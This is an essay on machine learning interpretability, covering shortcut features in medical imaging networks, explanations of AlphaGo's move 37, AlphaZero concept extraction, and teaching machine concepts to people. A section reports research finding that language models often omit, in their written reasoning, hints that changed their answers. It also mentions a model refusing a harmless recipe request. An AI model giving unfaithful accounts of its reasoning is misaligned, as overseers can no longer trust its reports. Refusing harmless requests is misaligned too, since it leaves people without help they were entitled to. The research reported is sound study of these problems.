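Suppose a collection contains 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from another where 1% do. A network that learned only to tell the hospitals apart, and gave one score to every X-ray from the first hospital and a lower score to every X-ray from the second, would have an AUC of about 0.78, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5.

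Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia work on X-rays from other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, the networks did better on X-rays from the hospital systems that had supplied their training data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* explains their predictions by saying that they had learned where each X-ray was taken, and describes COVID-19 networks that did the same.

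A radiologist might never notice a difference in contrast that identifies a particular hospital's X-ray machine. A feature that people can't see can therefore stand for something familiar and medically irrelevant, such as the hospital where the image was taken. Researchers could check for this artefact because they had a record of which hospital each X-ray came from.

### Race from X-rays

The origin of the signal is less clear in networks that predict a patient's race from medical images. Radiologists do no better than chance at this, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) treated race as a social category rather than a biological one, and trained networks to predict the race that patients reported for themselves. On chest X-rays, including ones from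 hospitals not used in training, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99. They were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team tested several possible explanations by trying to predict race without the images:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

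None performed nearly as well as the networks. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which include the bones, barely affected the networks' performance. They usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, so the signal did not come from one place. They even worked on X-rays that the team had filtered until people could no longer make out any anatomy.

Performance also held up when the team trained networks on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. The team concluded that the networks did not depend on local differences in how staff took the images. But staff can use the same machine in different ways. They can take a chest X-ray from back to front or from front to back, and front-to-back X-rays are common for patients too ill to leave their beds. If the proportion of such X-rays differs between racial groups, a network could use the direction as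 a clue to race.

Later work supports this explanation for part of the signal. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter's finding that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to race prediction. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who could predict race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without using the image's layout. Brightness depends on both the patient's body and the machine's settings, so the signal they found could come from either. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that randomly altering images during training made race harder to detect.

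Similarly, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) describes networks that predicted race accurately from heart MRI scans even after the researchers had removed the heart from the image. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to flaws in the image, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. Real differences in patients' fat and artefacts of the scanning may therefore both be contributing. Nobody has yet established how much each contributes when networks predict race from X-rays.

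### What the tests can establish

If a network keeps its accuracy at a new hospital with different equipment, it probably does not depend on a quirk of the old one. It could still depend on a practice the hospitals share, such as X-raying very ill patients in bed. A loss of accuracy does not prove that the network relied on a quirk, either. Korot's retinal network, for example, probably did worse at Moorfields because of diseased eyes rather than an unfamiliar camera.

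Changing the image in a controlled way gives better evidence of what a network uses. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose chest diseases and then measured how well race could be read from their activations. On X-rays from a second hospital, the AUC for race was 0.62. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. On X-rays from the original hospital, neither method changed the AUC for race much. The sharp edge of a blacked-out region could itself become a shortcut. Even when an edit introduces no such artefact and changes the output, it does not establish whether the feature comes from the patient or the X-ray machine.

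Researchers can also check whether a network uses a feature it can detect by intervening inside the network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six networks and 230,697 X-rays. They could use the activations to tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. They then subtracted the average difference between the two groups from the activations and retrained the final step, which detects abnormalities. Its AUC fell by only 0.0015. Doing the same for heart failure, which was harder to read from the activations, lowered it by 0.018. The networks evidently contained far more information about race than the final step needed. However, the subtraction left some of that information in place, and a more flexible program could still read race from the adjusted activations with an AUC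 of 0.91. In a separate test with a nonlinear removal method, race again mattered much less than heart failure.

Finding a mechanism independently of the network provides a different kind of support. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, give the example of C-reactive protein, a blood protein that indicates inflammation and is linked to heart disease. For a long time, researchers could not tell whether the protein contributed to the disease or resulted from it. Studies that followed people over time found that the protein rose first. That makes it a better predictor, but obesity or diet could still affect both the protein and the disease.

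A known mechanism would give doctors a reason to expect a feature to work in new places. Researchers would still have to check that the network uses the feature, which Delavari's team did not do for their five retinal sex differences. The case for a newly discovered concept is strongest when researchers can measure the feature without the network, show that it comes from the body, and change the network's output by altering the feature.

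### Clinical trials in place of explanations

Few medical networks meet that standard, and some philosophers doubt that they need to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that careful testing of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. London would restrict each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable.

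This is a good argument against refusing to use a system only because nobody can explain it. Testing can also catch some systems that rely on shortcuts, even if nobody has identified the shortcut. A network that had learned only to recognise hospitals would fail a trial within a single hospital, because it would give every patient there the same score. Trials can reveal unequal performance too, if they are large enough to report results for each group. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AUC for detecting abnormalities differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, which an overall figure would not show.

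The main reply is that a trial provides evidence about conditions like its own. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical wherever a patient takes it, but a scan depends on the machine, its settings and its software, all of which hospitals change. Restricting a system to its trial conditions works only if doctors know which conditions matter, and that is hard to tell when nobody knows what feature the system uses.

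Recent evidence on lung scans partly supports the reply. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, studied systems that find and measure small growths in the lungs. Image sharpness affected how reliably the systems measured the growths, and noise affected whether they detected them. The technical information stored with a scan was not enough to identify these conditions. An American registry monitors imaging AI by comparing the AI's outputs with radiologists' reports, which can show that performance has changed. Soliman argues that this comparison cannot show whether a change in scanning caused the change in performance, and recommends also checking whether incoming scans fall within the range on which the system was validated.

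Such checks would preserve much of London's position, because hospitals can measure sharpness and noise without understanding the concept behind a judgment. But they protect only against changes that someone has thought to measure. If a network depends on an unidentified feature, a hospital could alter that feature without noticing, and would find out only by continuing to test the results.

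## Reasons that experts supply after the machine has judged

When a system's judgment proves right and nobody can identify the feature behind it, experts often supply a reason themselves. That reason may help people understand the judgment, or it may have nothing to do with how the system reached it. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol.

### Move 37 and its explanations

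Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Lee had a stone on the right-hand side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo, playing black, placed one diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent towards the edge. The opponent gains territory there, and the attacker gains influence, meaning strength towards the centre that may be useful later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalls that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line, the move normally concedes too much territory.

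Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, took AlphaGo's move 37 for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post by someone who watched live. One answer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes him putting the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it somewhere else. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one member had heard that leading Chinese professionals laughed at the move. After AlphaGo won, another member replied that the professionals might have to re-evaluate their criticism. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna et al. that he and his colleagues spent an hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

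Players soon offered reasons for the move. On the day of the game, *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) linked it to AlphaGo's unusual 15th move and its follow-up at move 29, and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Fan Hui, a professional who was advising the AlphaGo team, was puzzled for about ten seconds and then saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explained AlphaGo's general style as a masterful use of influence across the whole board. Silver says that players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable.

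David Wu, the main developer of the open-source Go program KataGo, plays down the move in the online discussion. Modern programs rate the position about the same before and after it. Both players had other options that were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. Wu thinks the move involves no critical tactics and that a player would choose it only because they intuitively like the positions it leads to. Wu doubts that anyone could explain it in words that would be of practical use.

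The reasons that players gave could explain why AlphaGo chose the move, why a human might choose it, or neither, if they were stories fitted to a known success. Hindsight clearly played a part. Commentators first suspected an error and later admired the move, but the main thing they had learned in between was that AlphaGo won. If Wu is right, the move contributed little to the win. If AlphaGo had lost, commentators could easily have cited the same move as an example of a computer giving away territory.

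But the reasons are more than hindsight. A forum member pointed out on the day of the game that the professional Takemiya had played similar moves even further from the edge, so the idea had a human precedent. KataGo would play the same move after making one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). The move is therefore probably sound, and influence is a good human reason to play it. But this does not show that anything in AlphaGo's calculation corresponded to that reason.

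### What AlphaGo calculated

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. The team trained one of these, the policy network, on about 30 million moves by strong human players, so it estimated how likely such a player was to choose each possible move. For move 37, its estimate was about 1 in 10,000. This figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was or why AlphaGo played it. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, so people can find moves this rare too.

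A second network, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from any position. It had learned from 30 million games in which an improved policy network played against itself. During the search, AlphaGo tried sequences of moves and used the value network to score the resulting positions. For some positions, a faster and cruder policy also played the game to the end, which gave a second estimate.

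Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper on AlphaGo describes how the search chose which move to try next. Each move's priority was its average result so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose a conventional move has P = 0.2 and an unusual, untried move has P = 0.0001. The search would have to try the conventional move 1,999 times before the two bonuses were equal. AlphaGo therefore seems to have chosen move 37 despite its policy network, because the positions that followed scored well.

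KataGo seems to arrive at the move differently. Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search. That network learned from the program's own games, so the figure estimates how likely a strong program, rather than a person, would be to play the move. Two programs can evidently agree on a move for different reasons, so an explanation that is true of one may not hold for the other.

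It is also unclear what AlphaGo's reason would look like. "The search gave this move the best results" is true, but it is equally true of AlphaGo's other moves. A fuller answer would have to cover many simulated continuations and the value network's score for each. Nobody knows what the weights behind those scores represent, and there may be no short reason to find. KataGo's 25% is more hopeful, because it suggests that a single network can recognise the move at once. Researchers might be able to isolate a concept behind that recognition, as Schut and colleagues tried to do with AlphaZero.

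### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the judgment, and plausible if it sounds right to the people who hear it. It can be either one without the other. For example, a printout of AlphaGo's weights and every position it searched before a move would be faithful, but nobody would feel that it explained the move.

Three questions help to tell whether a plausible reason is also faithful. Does the reason predict the system's judgments in new cases? Does changing the cited factor change the judgment? Would experts have explained the opposite judgment just as readily?

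Strong Go players already test their theories against KataGo. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who describes predicting that a change to a sequence will raise KataGo's score by half a point, finding that the change lowers the score by three points, and then revising the theory. A reason that survives many such predictions is worth having, but it could still be unfaithful, because it might cite something that is only correlated with the real cause, as smoking was with being male in Kumejima.

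Morse also describes a case in which nobody checked an explanation and it turned out to be wrong. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. KataGo's third move in the first game was very odd, and Shin concluded that it was playing to exploit him rather than choosing the best moves. Morse also assumed that KataGo was in its handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents. This was plausible, but the organisers had not turned that mode on. Shin lost the game and said afterwards that his belief had made him play too defensively. He won the other two games.

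A more direct test is to change the factor that the expert cited. If move 37 depended on the stones from moves 15 and 29, as Kierulf suggested, taking those stones off the board should make a program rate the move lower. Anyone can try this with KataGo, but the result would apply only to KataGo, and removing two stones changes much else about the position.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are meant to show what a network relied on in an image, depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed drastically. Some methods produced maps that did, but the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided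 Grad-CAM, barely changed even after the team had randomised the upper layers. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph. They looked convincing because people also find edges important, but they revealed little about what the network had learned.

Baker and Fan's account of AlphaGo's style shows why it also matters whether experts could have explained the opposite judgment. In one game, AlphaGo gave up territory to gain influence, and they credit its fine judgment of influence. In another, it placed six stones in a row on the second line, which gave its opponent influence in exchange for only four points of territory. Their explanation is that the value of influence depends on context. Both explanations may well be right, but that principle would have fitted almost any winning move. It would be informative only if it specified in advance which contexts favour influence.

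### Language models' reasons for their own answers

Language models can fluently describe how they reached an answer. Researchers can test these descriptions by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and are now well behind the best, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

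Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to train models to give more faithful reasons. Their models wrote an explanation and then a claim that a program could check. The training encouraged the models to encode the program's verdict in their activations while writing the explanation, so that a simple classifier could read it. In an artificial task, this made the claim depend more on the explanation. Replacing the activations behind the explanation changed the claim in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% after ordinary training.

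But the explanations did not always improve. When the models explained computer code, the classifier could identify the verdict from their activations 98.6% of the time, and the models' claims were correct, yet their explanations described unrelated algorithms. These were very small models, so larger ones may do better. The experiment shows that a model can have the right information in its activations while writing an explanation that does not reflect it.

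### Language models as commentators on game engines

A language model asked to explain a chess or Go engine's move faces another difficulty, because it did not choose the move. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a Go language model called LoGos, whose training data included more than 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed and about 100,000 comments, mostly separate from that analysis. The model could therefore learn good moves from one source and convincing commentary from the other, with little to ensure that the two matched. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites earlier findings that Go language models can play appropriate moves but explain them inaccurately. The paper also tests a version of LoGos on atari, a threat to capture stones. The model could usually tell when a move was clearly bad, but struggled to judge the strategic value of an atari.

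A commentator that comments on everything is also hard to learn from. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) found that GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about every chess move, whether the move was routine or a critical sacrifice.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether such reasons hold up in new positions. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, to find the best move and a weaker alternative for each. They then showed a language model four positions that could follow from each move and asked what distinguished the two groups. The model had to answer with a motif, a short computer program that checks whether a statement such as "Black has a pawn on d6" is true or false for any position.

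Press and Golubev tested each motif on 24 positions that the model had not seen. Eight followed from the best move, eight from the weaker move, and eight began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. Each motif was supposed to return "true" only for the first eight, and its score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
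|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

When asked directly, the models mostly picked out superficial details. One motif from Fable 5 required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted the examples, but it also fitted every position in which a later mistake had lost the advantage, so it scored zero.

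Press and Golubev propose BinProp, a method that tests motifs before using them as reasons. A language model suggests general motifs, and BinProp keeps those that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the motifs that best separate the positions that follow that move from those that follow the alternative.

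The improvement is large, but even the best scores are low. Because a score is the lowest of three accuracies, random answers would score about 35% on average. The models' motifs probably score below this because they tend to give the same answer for similar positions, so a motif that is wrong about one position in a group is often wrong about most of them.

Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. They preferred the explanation with the higher score 60.8% of the time, and two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Experts' preference for an explanation is therefore a rather weak guide to whether it will hold in the next position.

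Press and Golubev make clear that their score tests whether a motif predicts Stockfish's verdicts, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Many of the motifs are familiar ideas, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. A language model that proposes such motifs could explain a move well in human terms and still miss a concept that only the engine has.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a single language model called QUEEN both plays and gives its reasons, so no separate commentator is needed. But as the experiment with hints showed, a model's account of its own answer can still leave out what determined that answer.

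### When an after-the-fact reason is enough

A good justification need not describe how anyone found the answer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a loose analogy, but the proof doesn't need to mention the analogy. Wu thinks that move 37 differs only in degree from the intuitive moves of top professionals, who may also be unable to say how they found them. It would be odd to reject a sound argument for AlphaGo's move because it doesn't describe how AlphaGo found the move, since many arguments for Lee Sedol's moves would fail the same test.

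This defence works when people can check the reason without relying on the system's verdict. Press and Golubev left forced checkmates out of their test because the sequence of moves is already the explanation, and anyone can play through it regardless of how the engine found it. Similarly, the retinal sex differences that Delavari's team confirmed by measurement are facts about eyes even if no network uses them.

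Move 37 is harder to justify this way. Wu says its value depends on how the game develops over the next 50 to 100 moves, and nobody can play through all the possibilities. The best evidence that the influence was worth the territory comes from programs like KataGo. Citing influence makes the move easier to remember and discuss but adds little independent support for it.

Even a reason that people can check supports only the judgment it was given for. Suppose a network flags an X-ray for pneumonia, and a radiologist then finds a cloudy patch in the lung. The patch justifies the diagnosis, but if the network flagged the X-ray because of the hospital it came from, the radiologist's reason would give doctors false confidence in the network's next diagnosis.

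## Teaching people a machine's concept: AlphaZero and the grandmasters

People usually explain a surprising move after the game using ideas they already have, so they can easily miss what is new in it. To avoid this, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts without deciding beforehand what to look for, then tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best chess players. Each player saw example positions with AlphaZero's continuations and had to work out what mattered in them without any verbal explanation.

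### Extracting a concept from a choice between plans

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. If a concept guides its choice, the line of play it chooses should contain more of that concept than the lines it rejects. The team therefore paired each chosen line with one from the same tree that AlphaZero rated clearly worse, and recorded the network's activations at every position along both lines.

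They then looked for a concept vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the worse line at every step. If zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of the worse one, the problem is:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₘ|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and v · z is the weighted sum of activations that gives the concept's score. Minimising the total size of the entries of v pushes most of them to zero, which helps keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

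A vector of all zeros would satisfy these conditions, so a working version needs a minimum margin. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the worse one, and the margin is 1. The vector (1, 1) gives scores of 4 and 3, and (0.5, 0) gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so both qualify. The method selects the second vector because its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 2, and this vector gives the second activation no weight.

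Many vectors still fit a single pair of lines. The team narrowed them down by adding worse lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality.

They concentrated on positions where AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier version of itself rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 61% of the available points. The differences between the two versions come from what AlphaZero learned late in its training, which is more likely to be sophisticated.

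To decide which layers to search, the team passed positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. For example, if one activation were always twice another, the two would add only one to the rank. In one late layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In another, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544, respectively.

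The team treats rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. The raw board positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from human games, so variety does not explain the gap. But a direction need not correspond to a concept, and many of the 412 extra directions in the first layer could be noise. The comparison is more useful as a guide to where to search than as evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack.

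### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

The search produced many vectors that were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the team tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero's network could learn them. For each vector, they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the vector again scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one. They needed a student that understood chess but not this concept, so they took the latest saved version of the network that agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

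After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes evidently taught some general chess skill along with the concept.

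This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the rule for choosing a student, rather than to students that tried to learn and failed, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach. The rule would also eliminate a concept that every reasonably strong version of the network already had.

The second filter was for novelty. The team took the main directions in the activations from human games and measured how closely a combination of them could reproduce the concept vector. They did the same with an equal number of directions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

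novelty = ‖v − best match from human games‖² − ‖v − best match from AlphaZero's games‖²

For example, suppose v = (1, 2, 2), the human directions cover only the first two entries, and AlphaZero's cover only the last two. The human directions miss the final 2, for a squared error of 4, and AlphaZero's miss the initial 1, for a squared error of 1, so the novelty score is 3. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

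A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than grandmasters' games do. Grandmasters may still know the concept but seldom have a chance to use it, or distrust it in serious games.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop in the opening. The grandmaster moved it straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side uses one extra move in AlphaZero's line, so the resulting position differs only in that Black's pawn has advanced.

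That pawn helps shelter Black's king. Later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White comes out better if the pawn has moved to its new square, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original one.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. Many good chess games would fit that description. They also examined how the vector relates to concepts that people have labelled and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't identify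 what is distinctive about the concept either.

In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger on the chess site Lichess doubts that the grandmasters were missing a concept. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness, and may have rejected the bishop move because they overlooked the queen sacrifice several moves later. In that case they needed to calculate further rather than learn a new concept. This plausibly explains why the grandmasters missed the move. The team agrees that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but thinks that how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them are new.

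### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four players had held a world championship title of some kind. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved about four new puzzles per concept. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

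| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The players described some of the ideas as new or unnatural and found them difficult. One player called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

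The team reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if the study were repeated, and 0.12 looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and the total gain was 11. With eight rises and two falls, the changes vary least if five scores rose by two puzzles, three rose by one and two fell by one. The standard error must therefore be at least about 0.32. The article's main text does not explain how the team arrived at 0.12.

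With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be statistically significant by the usual test, but with a less even pattern it might not be. A cruder check uses only the direction of each change. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears from the printed figure.

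Even if the players did improve, learning the concepts may not be the reason. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they knew that these puzzles rewarded strange moves, and they may simply have looked harder for them. Schut and colleagues accept this is possible, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. But even a world champion does not usually know in advance that a position has an unobvious answer.

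The team could have settled the matter with a control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, or who studied one concept and took the test on another. They used the random-position control with the network students but not with people, presumably because few players reach this level and the puzzles take a long time. They describe the human study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

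Limited calculation, which the blogger raised, may explain the grandmasters' low initial scores but not their improvement, because studying a dozen or so positions does not make grandmasters noticeably better at calculating.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible measure of whether people had grasped AlphaZero's concepts, because someone who has a concept should be able to predict judgments that rely on it. It is a poorer measure of whether they had become better players, because a position may have two equally good moves, and a player could learn to imitate AlphaZero's style without winning more often.

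The study is evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but not that they can learn all of them. It searched only for concepts that take the form of sparse vectors, and it showed the grandmasters only those that a weaker network had already learned. If AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody could learn, this method would probably have missed or discarded them.

### Learning from machines outside the laboratory, and with controls

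Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to rate decades of professional players' decisions in ordinary play. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more moves that had no precedent. This is a far larger body of evidence than the study of four grandmasters, but it is less specific about what the players learned. Professionals now study with these programs every day, and some of the improvement could come from memorising good openings rather than learning a concept that applies to new positions.

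Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) did use control groups in the experiment they report in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. They paid 1,155 people to play a game in which a player makes ten moves through a network of linked positions. Each link wins or loses points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy is to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400, but people tend to avoid the losses and never find those links.

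The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing on new networks. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

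Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In each of the 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them it survived in every generation through the last. By then, four generations after the machines, people were learning only from other people.

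The control groups show that the machines caused the difference. However, the strategy is much easier to learn than AlphaZero's concepts. Most adults already have, and can put into words, the concept of taking a small loss now for a bigger gain later. The machines discovered that it worked in this game. Brinkmann and colleagues also designed the task so that people could learn the strategy. In their computer simulation, machines brought lasting benefits only when a discovery was hard for people to make but not too hard for them to pass on, and when learners copied the most successful players. They contrast this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has not so far given scientists new intuitions about them.

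### Using a concept and stating it

The players in this experiment also wrote down how they approached the game. In each generation of the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses. Some of the others may have used the strategy without being able to describe it, or may not have bothered to describe it because they knew that nobody in the next generation would read what they wrote. Learners saw only moves, so the strategy spread without written descriptions.

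Using a concept and stating it are different abilities, so each needs its own test. Researchers can test whether a person can use a concept by giving them new cases, as Schut and colleagues did. They can test a person's statement of the concept by giving it to someone who has not seen the examples and checking whether that second person can then handle new cases.

By these standards, the grandmasters made some progress in using AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody managed to state them. One grandmaster clearly explained that AlphaZero's quiet queen move protected a pawn, kept out an enemy knight and prepared a later advance. But these are reasons for one move in one position, and they would not help another player recognise the next position where the concept applies.

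Being able to state a concept is also not enough to use it. All four grandmasters could have explained what it means to provoke a weakness, but the one who faced the bishop puzzle still missed the move. Having AlphaZero's concept may partly mean knowing when a familiar idea outweighs the others, which is hard to put into a sentence and easier to learn from many examples.

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard that covers both achievements. Weak machine learning improves a program's predictions as it receives more data. Strong learning also requires the program to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. Ultra-strong learning requires it to teach people as well, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

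Muggleton and colleagues tested this standard in an experiment on a relational concept. Their program's written definition taught people the concept when examples had not, which is the comparison Michie's standard requires. The program could supply a definition because it produces logical rules, whereas AlphaZero has only activations. The grandmaster study also compared players with their own earlier scores rather than with players who had studied the same positions without AlphaZero's continuations. It therefore falls short of ultra-strong learning on both counts, even if the grandmasters did learn something. The training of ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's comes closer in one respect, because it included a description of the differences, but every participant received both the description and the practice.

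### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should coin words for machine concepts that no existing phrase captures, and that a useful word must be neither too detailed nor too general. For example, saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is too general to predict its next move, and a complete list of its activations is too detailed for anyone to reuse.

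Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept the objection that existing words can describe anything, given enough of them, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. Speakers of a language without the word "house" could still describe one, but they would struggle to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

They tried the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google that represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only that word's embedding. To capture Gemma's own notion of a good answer, they had it score several of its answers to each question, and trained the new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were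 "extremely not" good. The "extremely" good answers tended to be effusive, while the "extremely not" good ones included refusals, even of a request for a tiramisu recipe. People can thus learn a little about the model's standard by using the word and reading the answers.

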